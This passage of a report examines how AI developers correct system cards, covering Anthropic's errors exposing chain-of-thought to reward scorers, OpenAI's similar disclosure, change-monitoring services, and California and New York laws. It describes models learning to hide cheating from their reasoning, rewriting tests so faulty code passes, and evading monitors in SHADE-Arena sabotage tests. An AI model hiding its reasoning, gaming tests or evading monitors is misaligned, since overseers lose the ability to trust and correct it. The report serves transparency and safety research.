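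Leaving a card unchanged does have an advantage, because later cards often depend on it. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI wrote that it had applied the biological safeguards described in the GPT-5 card, which was then eight months old. It also took most of its assumptions about hackers from the GPT-5.3 Codex card. If OpenAI rewrote the GPT-5 card to describe a new safeguard, readers of the GPT-5.5 card could conclude that GPT-5.5 used it too, even if GPT-5.5 still used the old safeguard.

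Unless the law requires a particular kind of update, the best way to update a card depends on whether the model or its safeguards changed. When the model changes, an addendum is usually best, preferably published the same day, because readers need new test results more than new wording. Safeguards can change every few weeks, which is too often for an addendum each time, so the developer could instead keep the original description in the card, with its date, and link to a page that lists each later change.

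## Statements later found to be false

Developers sometimes discover weeks or months after a release that they misdescribed how they trained or tested a model. By then they are usually writing about a newer model, and the correction may appear only in that model's documents.

In the first version of the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic incorrectly wrote that the only questions from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, that it had used in training were the public training questions. It had used a reshuffled mix of the public training and test questions. Anthropic corrected the error on November 24, 2025, the day it released the model, and included both the original and corrected accounts in the changelog. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test questions with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used in training.

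Anthropic took longer to correct its statements about its models' written reasoning. These statements appear in the documents for four models, and the fullest correction is in a report on the last of those models.

### Why developers avoid scoring a model's reasoning

Researchers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for signs that the model is cheating or planning something harmful. The text is better evidence if the model has no incentive to make it look good.

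Training can give a model an incentive to leave misbehaviour out of its written reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores each attempt at a task, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. For example, a model that can't fix a faulty program might write in its reasoning that it will rewrite the test so that the program passes. If the scorer has access to the reasoning and lowers the score because of this admission, the model may learn to stop cheating, or it may learn to cheat without mentioning it. Someone who later reads reasoning from that model that doesn't mention cheating can't tell which it learned. Developers therefore try to hide the reasoning from the scorer.

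Anthropic doesn't treat a model's written reasoning as a full record, even when nothing has gone wrong. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it had little confidence in any frontier model to describe its reasoning completely and accurately. It relies on the weaker claim that a model can do only limited reasoning without writing it down. If the written reasoning never mentions a topic, the model probably isn't making elaborate plans about it. But some kinds of sabotage, such as deliberately doing slightly poor work, may not need elaborate plans.

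### What Anthropic disclosed in April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the code that assigns rewards in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (attempts at a task) for Mythos Preview. The error occurred in only three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, but the company gave no percentage for those models.

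Giving a scorer access to the model's reasoning doesn't necessarily change the score. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet has the right total will give the same reward whatever the model wrote beforehand. But in some cases the scorers included preference models, which rate the overall quality of a response and could easily give a lower score for an admission of cheating.

Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the error had affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it. One of Anthropic's results supports this possibility. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Mythos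 Preview is also far more capable than those models, so the increase may be unrelated to the error.

Anthropic had already reported a different error of the same type in the Opus 4.6 card, writing that the reward signal had taken the reasoning into account in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes, mostly late in training. All of these episodes involved a simulated user asking for long reports on topics related to misuse. None of the card's changelog entries up to March 6 mentions this passage, so it was probably in the original version. These tasks differ from the three kinds in the April report, which supports treating the two errors as separate.

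### What the older cards said

Anthropic's statements about rewards and reasoning changed several times in four months:

| Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote | How it stands after the April report |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 5, 2025 | Opus 4.5 card | Training included no rewards or penalties based on the reasoning | Not contradicted |
| February 5, 2026 | Opus 4.6 card | Anthropic tried to avoid influencing the reasoning, but an error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes | Incomplete, because another error affected the model too |
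| February 17, 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 card | Anthropic did not consider the reasoning when providing rewards | False |
| April 7, 2026 | Mythos Preview risk report | An error affected about 8% of episodes, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Fullest account |

Anthropic added the statement about Opus 4.5 after launch. In the December 5 changelog, it recorded adding a paragraph to Section 6.5 to clarify that it had "continued our practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". The launch version of that section gave no assurance on this point. The new paragraph states categorically that reinforcement learning "did not include any rewards or penalties" based on the reasoning, as with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

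The changelog entry leaves out the caveat in the paragraph's second sentence. At earlier stages of training, Anthropic had taught Opus 4.5 partly with reasoning text written by previous models, and a model can pick up habits from such text. In a footnote to the April report, Anthropic traced this practice back through a chain of models to some that did have an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. The effects of the error could also be passed on if one of the affected models supplies reasoning text for training a later one.

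The Opus 4.5 statement may well be true, since the April report doesn't name that model among those affected. But two months after adding it, Anthropic described the same practice more cautiously in the Opus 4.6 card, writing that "as with the Claude 4.5 models", it had "attempted to avoid" any direct influence on the reasoning. If an error were later found in the older models, the Opus 4.5 statement would be false, but the Opus 4.6 statement would still be true because it describes only an attempt.

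Twelve days later, Anthropic returned to a categorical statement in a footnote on page 77 of the Sonnet 4.6 card, writing that, "as with other recent models", it had not considered the contents of the reasoning when providing rewards. The April report shows that this was false for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's recent disclosure of the smaller error in Opus 4.6 had already shown that it was false for "other recent models". The footnote may be left over from an earlier card. Anthropic says elsewhere in the Sonnet 4.6 card that it kept its old descriptions of capability tests where the methods had not changed.

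Anthropic revised both February cards on March 6 to lower the reported BrowseComp scores, but did not change the passages about reasoning. Those revisions came a month before the April report, so they can't show whether Anthropic has amended the passages since. If it has not, the only correction to the Sonnet 4.6 footnote is a sentence on page 14 of a report about another model. Only selected partners could use that model at the time, so ordinary Sonnet 4.6 customers had little reason to read the report.

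In the introduction to its April report, Anthropic acknowledges "errors in our training, monitoring, evaluation, and security processes" but doesn't name the older models. It says only that it found these errors while developing Mythos Preview, an early version of which was in wide internal use by February 24. Anthropic could therefore have known about the error when it edited the two cards on March 6, or found it afterwards.

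### What else in the cards depends on the statement

Correcting the footnote alone would not be enough, because Anthropic used the reasoning text as evidence elsewhere in both cards.

In the Sonnet 4.6 card, the footnote is attached to the definition of "unfaithful thinking". For this measure, an AI judge looks for anything in the model's private reasoning that would surprise someone who had seen only its answers. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.6 appeared to be its safest model yet on broad measures of deception, sabotage, unfaithful thinking and power-seeking. A model that had learned to write inoffensive reasoning would also do well on the unfaithful thinking measure. The error probably didn't produce the good score, but readers can't rule that out, contrary to the footnote.

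The Opus 4.6 card reports that in SHADE-Arena, Opus 4.6 mentioned its secret side task in its reasoning only 26% of the time, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5. As a result, Opus 4.6 evaded the monitor more often than previous models when using extended reasoning, succeeding 18% of the time. Anthropic suggested two possible reasons why its newer models don't reliably mention such tasks: they had learned from the reasoning of earlier models, and they sometimes wrote reasoning-like text in their answers, where training can affect it. The larger scoring error is a third possible reason, but a reader of the March version of the card wouldn't know to consider it.

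Anthropic tested whether the wording of Opus 4.6's reasoning carried a hidden code. It retrained an early version of the model on 11,000 of the model's mathematical transcripts, once with the original reasoning and once with a paraphrase that would have destroyed such a code. The two resulting models did about equally well, so the original wording probably did not carry one. Anthropic got a similar result for Mythos Preview. But the test can't detect what a model has learned to leave out, and penalizing reasoning that looks bad is more likely to teach a model to omit things than to use a hidden code.

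### The criticism from Redwood Research

The fullest outside criticism is *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought.) Redwood argues that after finding the first error in Opus 4.6, Anthropic should have changed its development process at least enough to prevent the same kind of error from happening again. Instead, a larger one went unnoticed through the training of three models.

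Redwood describes a third case, involving Claude Opus 4. Scorers had also seen that model's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. That information also came out in a later risk report, after what Redwood calls a miscommunication that METR helped clear up.

Redwood suggests that someone could have caught the larger error by inspecting 100 random examples of exactly what the scorers received, though it admits that it is speculating about Anthropic's internal arrangements. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them only about once in 4,000 tries. For the smaller error, a sample of that size would find nothing at least 99% of the time. Redwood also proposes an automatic check, in which the developer alters only the reasoning in a transcript and sees whether the score changes. It estimates that noticing the error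 in the February models would have taken a few hours of work, and that building a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of weeks.

These estimates assume that the person checking knows to look for exposed reasoning, and they come from people who already know what the error was. But even if Redwood is wrong by a factor of ten, the check would have required few resources compared with training a frontier model.

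Redwood Research credits Anthropic for disclosing the errors and encourages it to continue. It notes that Anthropic's safety argument doesn't depend much on the reasoning text, so the company may have been more careful with things that mattered more to its argument. Redwood's main concern is that future models may be dangerous enough for a mistake like this to have serious consequences. It also expects AI systems to do more of the development work, with less human checking. Anthropic had conceded part of this in its April report, which said the errors reflected a standard of rigour that would be insufficient for more capable models.

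Redwood doesn't think the accidents are the main reason Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its researchers, guesses that ordinary training has a larger effect. Claude sometimes reasons in its visible answers, which Anthropic does score, and what it learns there may carry over to its private reasoning. If Greenblatt is right, a card could truthfully state that no scorer saw the private reasoning and still give readers too much confidence in that reasoning.

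### OpenAI finds the same problem

Redwood criticized Anthropic for letting scorers see its models' reasoning, and praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this. Soon afterwards, in May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same mistake.

OpenAI had built a system to detect this kind of scoring automatically and run it on past training. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected scorer had judged 1.5% of the attempts in the relevant training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.4 Instant was affected as well. The comparison with Anthropic's 8% is rough, because OpenAI did not make clear how much of the model's whole training the 1.5% refers to. (Redwood's review also gives 8% for all three Anthropic models, although Anthropic gave that figure only in its account of Mythos Preview.)

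OpenAI went further than Anthropic in testing whether the error had done any damage. It found that access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the scores, and that a measure of how much the reasoning reveals about a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got about the same result, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

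Redwood's reviewer found most of this convincing and wrote that it removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare but important statements. If GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a desire for power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the scorer had marked down only those, the model could have learned to stop mentioning it while OpenAI's overall measure hardly changed. The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the error had made the models suppress such statements.

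Outsiders can't settle the question, partly because OpenAI kept the total amount of reinforcement learning secret for commercial reasons. A tiny share of an enormous training run can still be more training than most published experiments use. OpenAI did report that all but one of its experiments applied this pressure to more examples than the training of any released model had. But those experiments concerned other properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, and a model might learn to hide its goals faster or more slowly than it learns to sound confident.

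The way OpenAI published the correction may be more useful to other developers than the result. OpenAI gave Redwood a draft in advance, and Redwood complained that crucial information was missing. OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions, but the reviewer still wrote that the final version would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively.

### Which document should carry the correction

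A developer can report an error in a single notice separate from any model's card, as OpenAI did in its post, or amend every card that contains the false statement.

A separate notice suits an error that affects several models. The developer can explain once what went wrong, list the affected models, and include new experiments that would be out of place in a card about tests done before release. Outsiders can review the notice as a whole, and it is easier to notice than a changelog entry. Anthropic's December entry about reasoning text, for example, appears alongside corrections of two typos and a wrong figure number.

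One argument for leaving the old card alone is that it records what the developer believed at release. If Anthropic deleted the Sonnet 4.6 footnote, later readers couldn't tell that the company had released the model under a mistaken belief about its training.

People who consult a system card to learn how a developer trained a model may not search for later posts that correct it. They will read the false statement and may repeat it. The developer may repeat it too, since new cards often refer to old ones or reuse their text. Amending the card also makes the developer look for other conclusions that relied on the statement, such as the explanation for the SHADE-Arena result in the Opus 4.6 card. In a general notice, the developer can easily say that an error had no significant effect without checking those conclusions.

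A developer can add a short correction to the card that keeps the old wording and links to a longer notice. Anthropic used this method in the Opus 4.6 card, with a dated note about the sabotage report. In the Sonnet 4.6 card, it could leave the footnote and add: "Correction, April 7, 2026: this is wrong. An error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward code in some training episodes." The developer could publish the correction as soon as it confirmed the error, and add the link after investigating the effects.

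Anthropic's April report covers all three models in one place, as a separate notice would. But the disclosure is two short paragraphs in a section on whether training had contaminated the evaluations, and nothing in the title or introduction would lead a reader to it. A notice with its own title would have been easier to find and to link to from the older cards.

A good notice would also list the models the developer checked and found unaffected. Anthropic's categorical statement about Opus 4.5 also covers Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. The April report names two older models that had the error, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic later checked the three 4.5 models.

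## Whether readers of the original learn of the change

No published study appears to have measured how often people who read a system card on release day learn of later corrections. The available evidence is indirect and comes mostly from where developers announced their revisions and from what later copies and analyses of the cards contain.

### Where developers announce revisions

Developers publicize new models through launch posts, social media and the press, but they rarely use these channels when they change an old system card. The table lists where they announced some of the main revisions from 2024 to 2026.

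| Revision | Notice in the card | Announcement elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| o1: which checkpoint OpenAI used for which tests, December 2024 | Footnote after the references | None known |
| GPT-4.5: loss of the line "not a frontier model", February 2025 | None known | None known from OpenAI, but TechCrunch and Fortune reported it |
| Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6: lower BrowseComp scores, March 2026 | Changelog | Blog post that the changelog links to |
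| Sonnet 4.6: false statement about rewards and reasoning, April 2026 | None known | Two paragraphs in a report on another model |
| GPT-5.5: more detail on API safeguards, April 2026 | Sentence in the introduction | Same sentence on the landing page |
| Fable 5: replacement of the hidden safeguard, June 11, 2026 | Changelog | Post on X and statements to journalists |
| Fable 5: alignment risk from "low" to "very low", June 25, 2026 | Changelog | None known |

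Only the change to the Fable 5 safeguard got wide publicity, because AI researchers had protested. Willison quoted the statement that Anthropic gave to WIRED, and Anthropic also posted about the change from its developer account on X. These statements were about the safeguard, so people who followed the dispute had no reason to suspect that Anthropic had also corrected the model's name on figures in three sections of the card that day. Anthropic corrected the risk rating two weeks later and seems to have noted this only in the card itself, so readers would have had to open it again to find out.

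OpenAI posts news about its cards on a central page, Deployment safety. In autumn 2026, the page listed eight recent updates, including new cards for a hacking model and an image generator, an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra and an October 29 update for GPT-6 Luna. All eight were new cards, addenda or dated updates about a model, and none announced a correction to the text of an existing card. Someone who checks the page every week would therefore learn of an addendum but could miss an edit, which is another reason for developers to prefer addenda for important additions.

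OpenAI (2026) has a feed for its product release notes, which software can follow to alert people to new entries. Entries from early June cover advertising in the UK and an update to its Codex app. The feed suits customers who want to know that ChatGPT has changed, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to offer a feed or an email alert for changes to the text of system cards. Both have contact details for the businesses that pay to build on their models, so they could easily write to those customers about a serious correction, while researchers, officials and journalists would have to sign up to be told.

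A notice on a card's own page reaches only readers who find that page, and OpenAI's cards may now be harder to find. On September 5, 2026, OpenAI removed several system cards and technical reports from the list on its safety page and added a "Load more" button, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026). The older documents probably still appear when readers click the button.

Even people who are looking for a change can miss a notice that is one click away, and few ordinary readers would search as carefully. In May 2025, a freelance journalist wrote *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, about a promise in the company's safety framework. The journalist later added a note at the top saying that Anthropic's version-history page doesn't explicitly highlight the change, but that a marked-up PDF linked there discusses it. The journalist had evidently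 not found the PDF before publishing, or had not thought it worth mentioning.

### What happened to readers of the first o1 card

Mowshowitz had sent OpenAI his questions before it added the section on checkpoints to the o1 card, so the company knew of at least one reader it could notify about the change. In April 2026, sixteen months after the addition, his post still had no note about the new section.

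The post therefore still contains his wrong guesses about which results came from the released model. Mowshowitz also wrote that he assumed OpenAI had run another round of dangerous-capability tests on the final o1 and o1 pro and confirmed the risk ratings, but that he wouldn't know until the company said so explicitly. OpenAI partly answered this in the new section, where it reported no such round for o1 and relied on its judgement that the earlier results still applied. Someone who reads only the review might credit OpenAI with tests it never reported.

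Mowshowitz may have heard about the new section and decided not to return to an old post. He publishes long reviews of many models, and updating them all would be a lot of unpaid work. But he is one of the main sources for people who don't read the cards. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), a newsletter article about comparing models, describes his reviews as often book-length and credits him with reconstructing the evidence for readers. An outdated review of his could mislead more people than an outdated copy of the card.

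The new section appears to have drawn no news coverage either. OpenAI added it at a poor time for coverage, on December 19, 2024, two weeks after the launch and a day before previewing its next major model, o3. By contrast, reporters were still covering the launch of GPT-4.5 when OpenAI deleted the line from that model's card.

Copies of the o1 card on other websites still have the text of December 5, 2024, without the added section. The people who posted them may never have learned about that section. Someone who finds one through a search engine sees a complete document under the right title, with no sign that OpenAI later published a fuller version.

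### Copies and analyses of the Fable 5 card

When a document contains a changelog, any later copy includes it too. For example, a third-party web copy of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) includes the June 11 changelog, so its readers can learn that Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard.

The changelog in the same copy has no entry for June 25, and the summary still gives the overall alignment risk as "low". A few pages later, in Section 2.1.2.1, Anthropic concludes that the risk "remains very low". A careful reader might notice the contradiction but couldn't tell which rating was right. Others might see the changelog and assume the text below it was up to date, but the date of the latest entry shows only that the copy is no older than that.

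Some companies keep a copy of a card because their products depend on the model. Bike4Mind, whose software treats AI models as interchangeable engines, saved a local copy of the 319-page Fable 5 card PDF after US export controls led Anthropic to suspend the model on June 12. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* describes the card as the contract the company had relied on, covering the model's safeguards, behaviour and abilities.

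Bike4Mind gives the file's size and length but not its version, and sends readers to Anthropic's landing page for "a fresh copy". A copy downloaded after June 25 would have had a different risk rating in its summary from one downloaded in mid-June. Because Bike4Mind treats the document as a contract, it would have been worth recording the date of the latest changelog entry to prevent confusion.

The version matters even more in an assessment of the card itself. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarizes a review by the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. The centre compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable the documents were. It didn't test the models. It found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark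 results. It also credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about test contamination, where a model has seen test material during training.

Simula's summary describes the models as shut down, so it dates from after June 12. By then, Anthropic had replaced the hidden safeguard and rewritten the card. Simula still criticizes the company for adding a measure that reduces performance on advanced tasks "without explicitly telling users". It doesn't specify a version of the card or mention that Anthropic had reversed the decision.

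This was a fair criticism of the card Anthropic published on June 9. The reviewers may have thought only the original decision mattered, or they may have worked from an early copy. Either way, someone who read the summary in late June would conclude that Anthropic was still secretly weakening some answers. How Anthropic revised the card was also relevant to a review of transparency.

Simula also argues that Anthropic reported declines in safety quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. This criticism depends on exact wording. To check it, readers need to know which version of the headlines the reviewers saw, because Anthropic made one of them more reassuring on June 25.

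### A comparison of 22 cards

Anyone who analyzes many cards together has to keep track of possible revisions to each. Campsie and colleagues, who write for the newsletter Free Systems, collected about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards, along with release pages and evaluation reports. They wanted to condense the most useful findings for each model into something the size of a Pokémon card.

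They warn that two developers may report the same benchmark but use different versions, tools or settings. In describing how they assembled the collection, they give its size and the average length of a system card (30,700 words), but no versions or download dates for the documents.

This may have done no harm, since the collection came out on September 10, 2026, about a week after the newest releases it covers, and most corrections to scores are small. But a summary that fits on a trading card has no room for a changelog, and its readers are unlikely to check the original. If a developer later lowers a score, the old number stays in the summary until someone compares the two. With a dated list of the source files, the authors could see which summaries to check.

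### Automated monitoring

Few people reread old cards, but a program can check them for changes. ConductAtlas, a commercial service that monitors company policies, saves copies of documents, compares each copy with the last and rates the severity of any change. It offers alerts for individual documents and a weekly email on the biggest changes across more than 350 platforms.

ConductAtlas (2026) began monitoring OpenAI's GPT-5 card on July 6, 2026, and had recorded 20 changes by September 30. The 15 changes it described were all to links to other articles or to the page's title. For the other five, it gave only the number of modified sentences, which was one or two. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists 11 changes between July 9 and August 20, again all to links or the title.

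Most of these false alarms come from the "Keep reading" list of recent articles at the bottom of the page. When OpenAI publishes something new, the list changes on several pages at once. By September 7, the service had recorded changes to both cards on the same day at least nine times. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI GPT-5 System Card* (2026) shows that on September 7 it reported changes to the article lists for GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

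A change to these links can also look like a change to a safety conclusion. The text on the GPT-5 page ends with OpenAI's statement that it has no definitive evidence the model could help a novice create severe biological harm, but is taking a precautionary approach. The list of articles comes straight after it. ConductAtlas (2026), in a comparison from September 5, treats the statement and the start of the list as one sentence and marks all of it as modified, although only the links had changed.

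ConductAtlas's written descriptions usually make clear that the safety text is the same, but some overstate the significance of the links. For GPT-5.5, ConductAtlas described the emphasis as "shifting toward newer model documentation" and noted that references to security incidents were gone. The simpler explanation is that OpenAI's page shows its latest articles and drops older ones.

Missed changes are a bigger problem than false alarms. The GPT-5 page that ConductAtlas monitors is a landing page of about 13 sentences, and the full card is in a separate document. If OpenAI changed the card but not the landing page, the service would not detect the change. For the same reason, it would have missed the deletion of a line on page 7 of the GPT-4.5 card's PDF.

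ConductAtlas saves the full PDF for some cards, including the Claude Sonnet 5 card, in which it counted 251 modified sentences. Its public comparison page doesn't show those sentences, only the hash of each file. ConductAtlas explains there that it captured both versions as PDFs and that they "cannot be text-compared".

ConductAtlas also gives a misleading date for the change. It lists July 14 as the day the change took effect, but that is the day it detected the change. The changelog entry is dated July 10, so the revised card could have been public for several days before any subscriber heard about it.

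ConductAtlas rated the Sonnet 5 revision low in severity, the same rating it gave the changes to the article links. That was reasonable for an update that explained how to reproduce a test result. But if real edits and changed links get the same rating, subscribers can't use it to decide which alerts to open. Someone who followed the GPT-5 page that summer could have received 20 alerts in 12 weeks, at least 15 of them about changes outside the card. People who get alerts like these tend to stop reading them. A low-rated change is also unlikely to appear in a weekly email about the biggest changes.

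Better software would fix much of this. A monitor could follow the link to the full card, extract its text and ignore the rest of the page. Deciding whether a changed sentence matters is harder, and may need a person who knows the subject.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit, does this kind of work by hand. On its Watchtower website, it tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and cases in which the companies appear to break them. Its reviewers look for contradictions that a text comparison would miss. For example, Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* contrasts two passages in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex. In the introduction, OpenAI wrote that it was activating the safeguards associated with the model's risk level. On page 29, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard in its own framework.

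The Midas Project also gets information by asking companies. In February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model, that scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a set of abstract puzzles. A spokesperson told the group that the evaluations of the older model still applied. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson added that Google had run additional safety evaluations. The public learned this from the Midas Project, much as the first readers of the o1 card learned about the earlier checkpoint from an employee's replies on social media.

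None of the cases Gallagher describes is an edit to a published card. Watchtower is useful for finding broken commitments, but neither it nor ConductAtlas reliably alerts people when the text of a card has changed.

### Evidence from scientific publishing

Researchers have studied the same problem in scientific journals for much longer. When a paper is seriously wrong, the journal can retract it, publicly withdrawing its support for the findings. Later papers that cite it show whether their authors knew about the retraction.

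Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined the passages in which later papers cited 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Of the 13,252 passages written after a retraction, only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged it. Hsiao and Schneider also found that retraction hardly changed how people wrote about the papers.

The 95% may include authors who knew about the retraction but didn't mention it, and others who finished writing before it was issued. But a retraction is the strongest notice a journal can give. Publishers usually post it on the paper's web page, and PubMed labels the entry. If so few authors mention a retraction, probably few readers notice a footnote at the end of a system card.

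Contacting people directly helps less than one might expect. Avenell, Bolland and colleagues (2022) ran a randomized trial of 88 medical reviews and guidelines that had cited retracted clinical trials. They judged that 45 of the 88 would probably reach different findings without the retracted work. They then sent up to three emails about each publication, sometimes to one author and sometimes also to co-authors or the journal's editor. About half the recipients replied. After a year, notices had appeared for only nine of the publications.

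Including co-authors made a reply more likely, but including the editor did not. People were no more likely to act when the retraction undermined their findings than when it made little difference. For system cards, this suggests that an email from the developer would inform some readers but would not by itself lead them to correct what they had written.

Journals also make unmarked edits. *The Existence of Stealth Corrections in Scientific Literature* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2025) reports 131 articles, published between 2005 and 2024, that publishers had changed without a correction note. The articles came from several publishers and fields. The researchers found some cases themselves and took others from social media and PubPeer, a website where people discuss flaws in published papers. Because the sample was not random, the study does not show how common unmarked edits are.

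The comparison with journals is imperfect because a retraction rejects a whole paper, whereas most revisions to a card affect a sentence or a number. Many people who cite the o1 card for some other fact have no need to mention the added section. Citations also show only what authors write, and many people who use a card never publish anything about it.

Developers have one advantage over journals, which is that they can reach their paying customers, but they are worse placed in most other respects. Published papers have permanent identifiers, and researchers can check their reference lists against databases of retractions. System cards have no equivalent, and they go out of date faster. A correction to a medical paper can still do some good if it takes two years to spread, because the paper may influence treatment for decades. Two years after the o1 card, few people were still deciding whether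 to use o1.

### Whether small notices bury important ones

A developer might object that announcing every change would make the problem worse. If Anthropic emailed subscribers about every spelling fix, they would soon ignore the emails, including the one about a risk rating. The ConductAtlas records for GPT-5 support this argument.

The objection is weaker for changelogs, because they are short. The June 11 changelog for Fable 5 has seven main entries, the first two updates to the Opus 4.6 card have six between them, and the first update to the Mythos Preview card has four. Only five of these 17 entries are purely about spelling, wording or format, and a reader can read all 17 in a few minutes. The order of the entries is more of a problem. The rewritten safeguard comes last in the Fable 5 list, and in the Mythos Preview list, corrections of two typing errors come before the correction of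 the quotation from the wrong model.

Developers could solve this by giving important changes more notice than minor ones. They would list every change in the changelog, with the important ones at the top, and also announce the important ones by email or on a page like OpenAI's. *Blueprints of Trust* proposes a version history that marks each change as major or minor, which would be enough to decide which changes to announce.

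But the developer would have to decide what counts as major, and it has an incentive to play down its own mistakes. The size of an edit doesn't show how important it is either. Anthropic added a single word when it changed "low" to "very low", while its switch to American spelling probably altered hundreds. It would be safer for a developer to treat any change as major if it affected a risk rating, a dangerous-capability result, the description of a safeguard or the version of the model that it tested. Under this rule, OpenAI's addition to the o1 card and both of the June revisions to the Fable 5 card would have counted as major, but the spelling changes would not.

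The rule would work only if developers also provided both the old and the new text. Without both, an outsider can't judge whether a change, such as the correction to the account of Eleos AI Research's findings, was major.

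## What laws, codes and company policies require

California, New York and the European Union all have rules on how developers must document their most capable models. The rules are fairly strict about the first report on a model but much looser about what a developer must do if that report is wrong. Only the EU's code of practice requires developers to list changes to a report, and they send that list to the regulator.

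### California's SB 53

California Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, has applied since the start of 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

In some earlier cards, OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves that certain models were "not a frontier model". SB 53 avoids this problem by using a computation threshold, but outsiders rarely know how much computation a model used, so they may still have to rely on the developer to say whether the law covers it.

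A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model. The basic report is short and covers matters such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card containing all this counts as the report. The required contents do not include which checkpoint the developer tested.

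The same deadline applies to a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. SB 53 does not define that phrase, but it requires each large developer to describe in its safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. The same change to similar models might therefore require a new report from one company but not from another.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes and cyberattacks by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping control. Most of the errors in Anthropic's changelogs, such as the BrowseComp scores, have little to do with such risks. The law also bars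 large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks.

Neither ban covers a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. This exception is hard to apply to an error that the developer discovers later. The false footnote about rewards and reasoning in Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 card is an example, assuming that SB 53 covers the model and that the footnote counts as a statement about managing catastrophic risk. If nobody at Anthropic knew about the error in February, the company has a good argument that it acted in good faith. A critic could reply that a categorical claim was unreasonable so soon after Anthropic had found a smaller error of the same kind.

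The text of SB 53 also leaves unclear whether the exception still protects a developer that learns the truth and leaves the false text online. The answer depends on whether the developer made the statement only once, on the day it published the card, or keeps making it for as long as the card is up. Repeating the claim in a new card would be much harder to defend.

SB 53 does not require developers to correct a transparency report, mark changes to it or keep the old version. It does have similar rules for other documents. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer that learns more about a critical safety incident after reporting it may file an amended report. If a developer redacts part of a published document, for instance to protect a trade secret, it must describe and justify the redaction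 as far as it safely can and keep the redacted text for five years. These redaction duties do not apply when a developer deletes a sentence from a system card because it regrets the wording.

Only the state attorney general can seek penalties for breaking these rules. The penalties apply only to large developers and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue.

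### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies much of SB 53 almost word for word. It has the same deadline for transparency reports, the same undefined term "substantially modified version", the same ban on false statements and the same good-faith exception. Like SB 53, it includes no duty to correct a report.

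New York is stricter in some other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

The act contains one penalty for failing to correct false information, a fine of $1,000 a day. It applies only to a separate filing in which large developers list their business names, addresses, owners and contact people, so it does not cover errors in a system card, such as a wrong risk rating.

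A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and have the power to make further rules. It may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, and it could plausibly require public changelogs for system cards without another law.

### The EU code of practice

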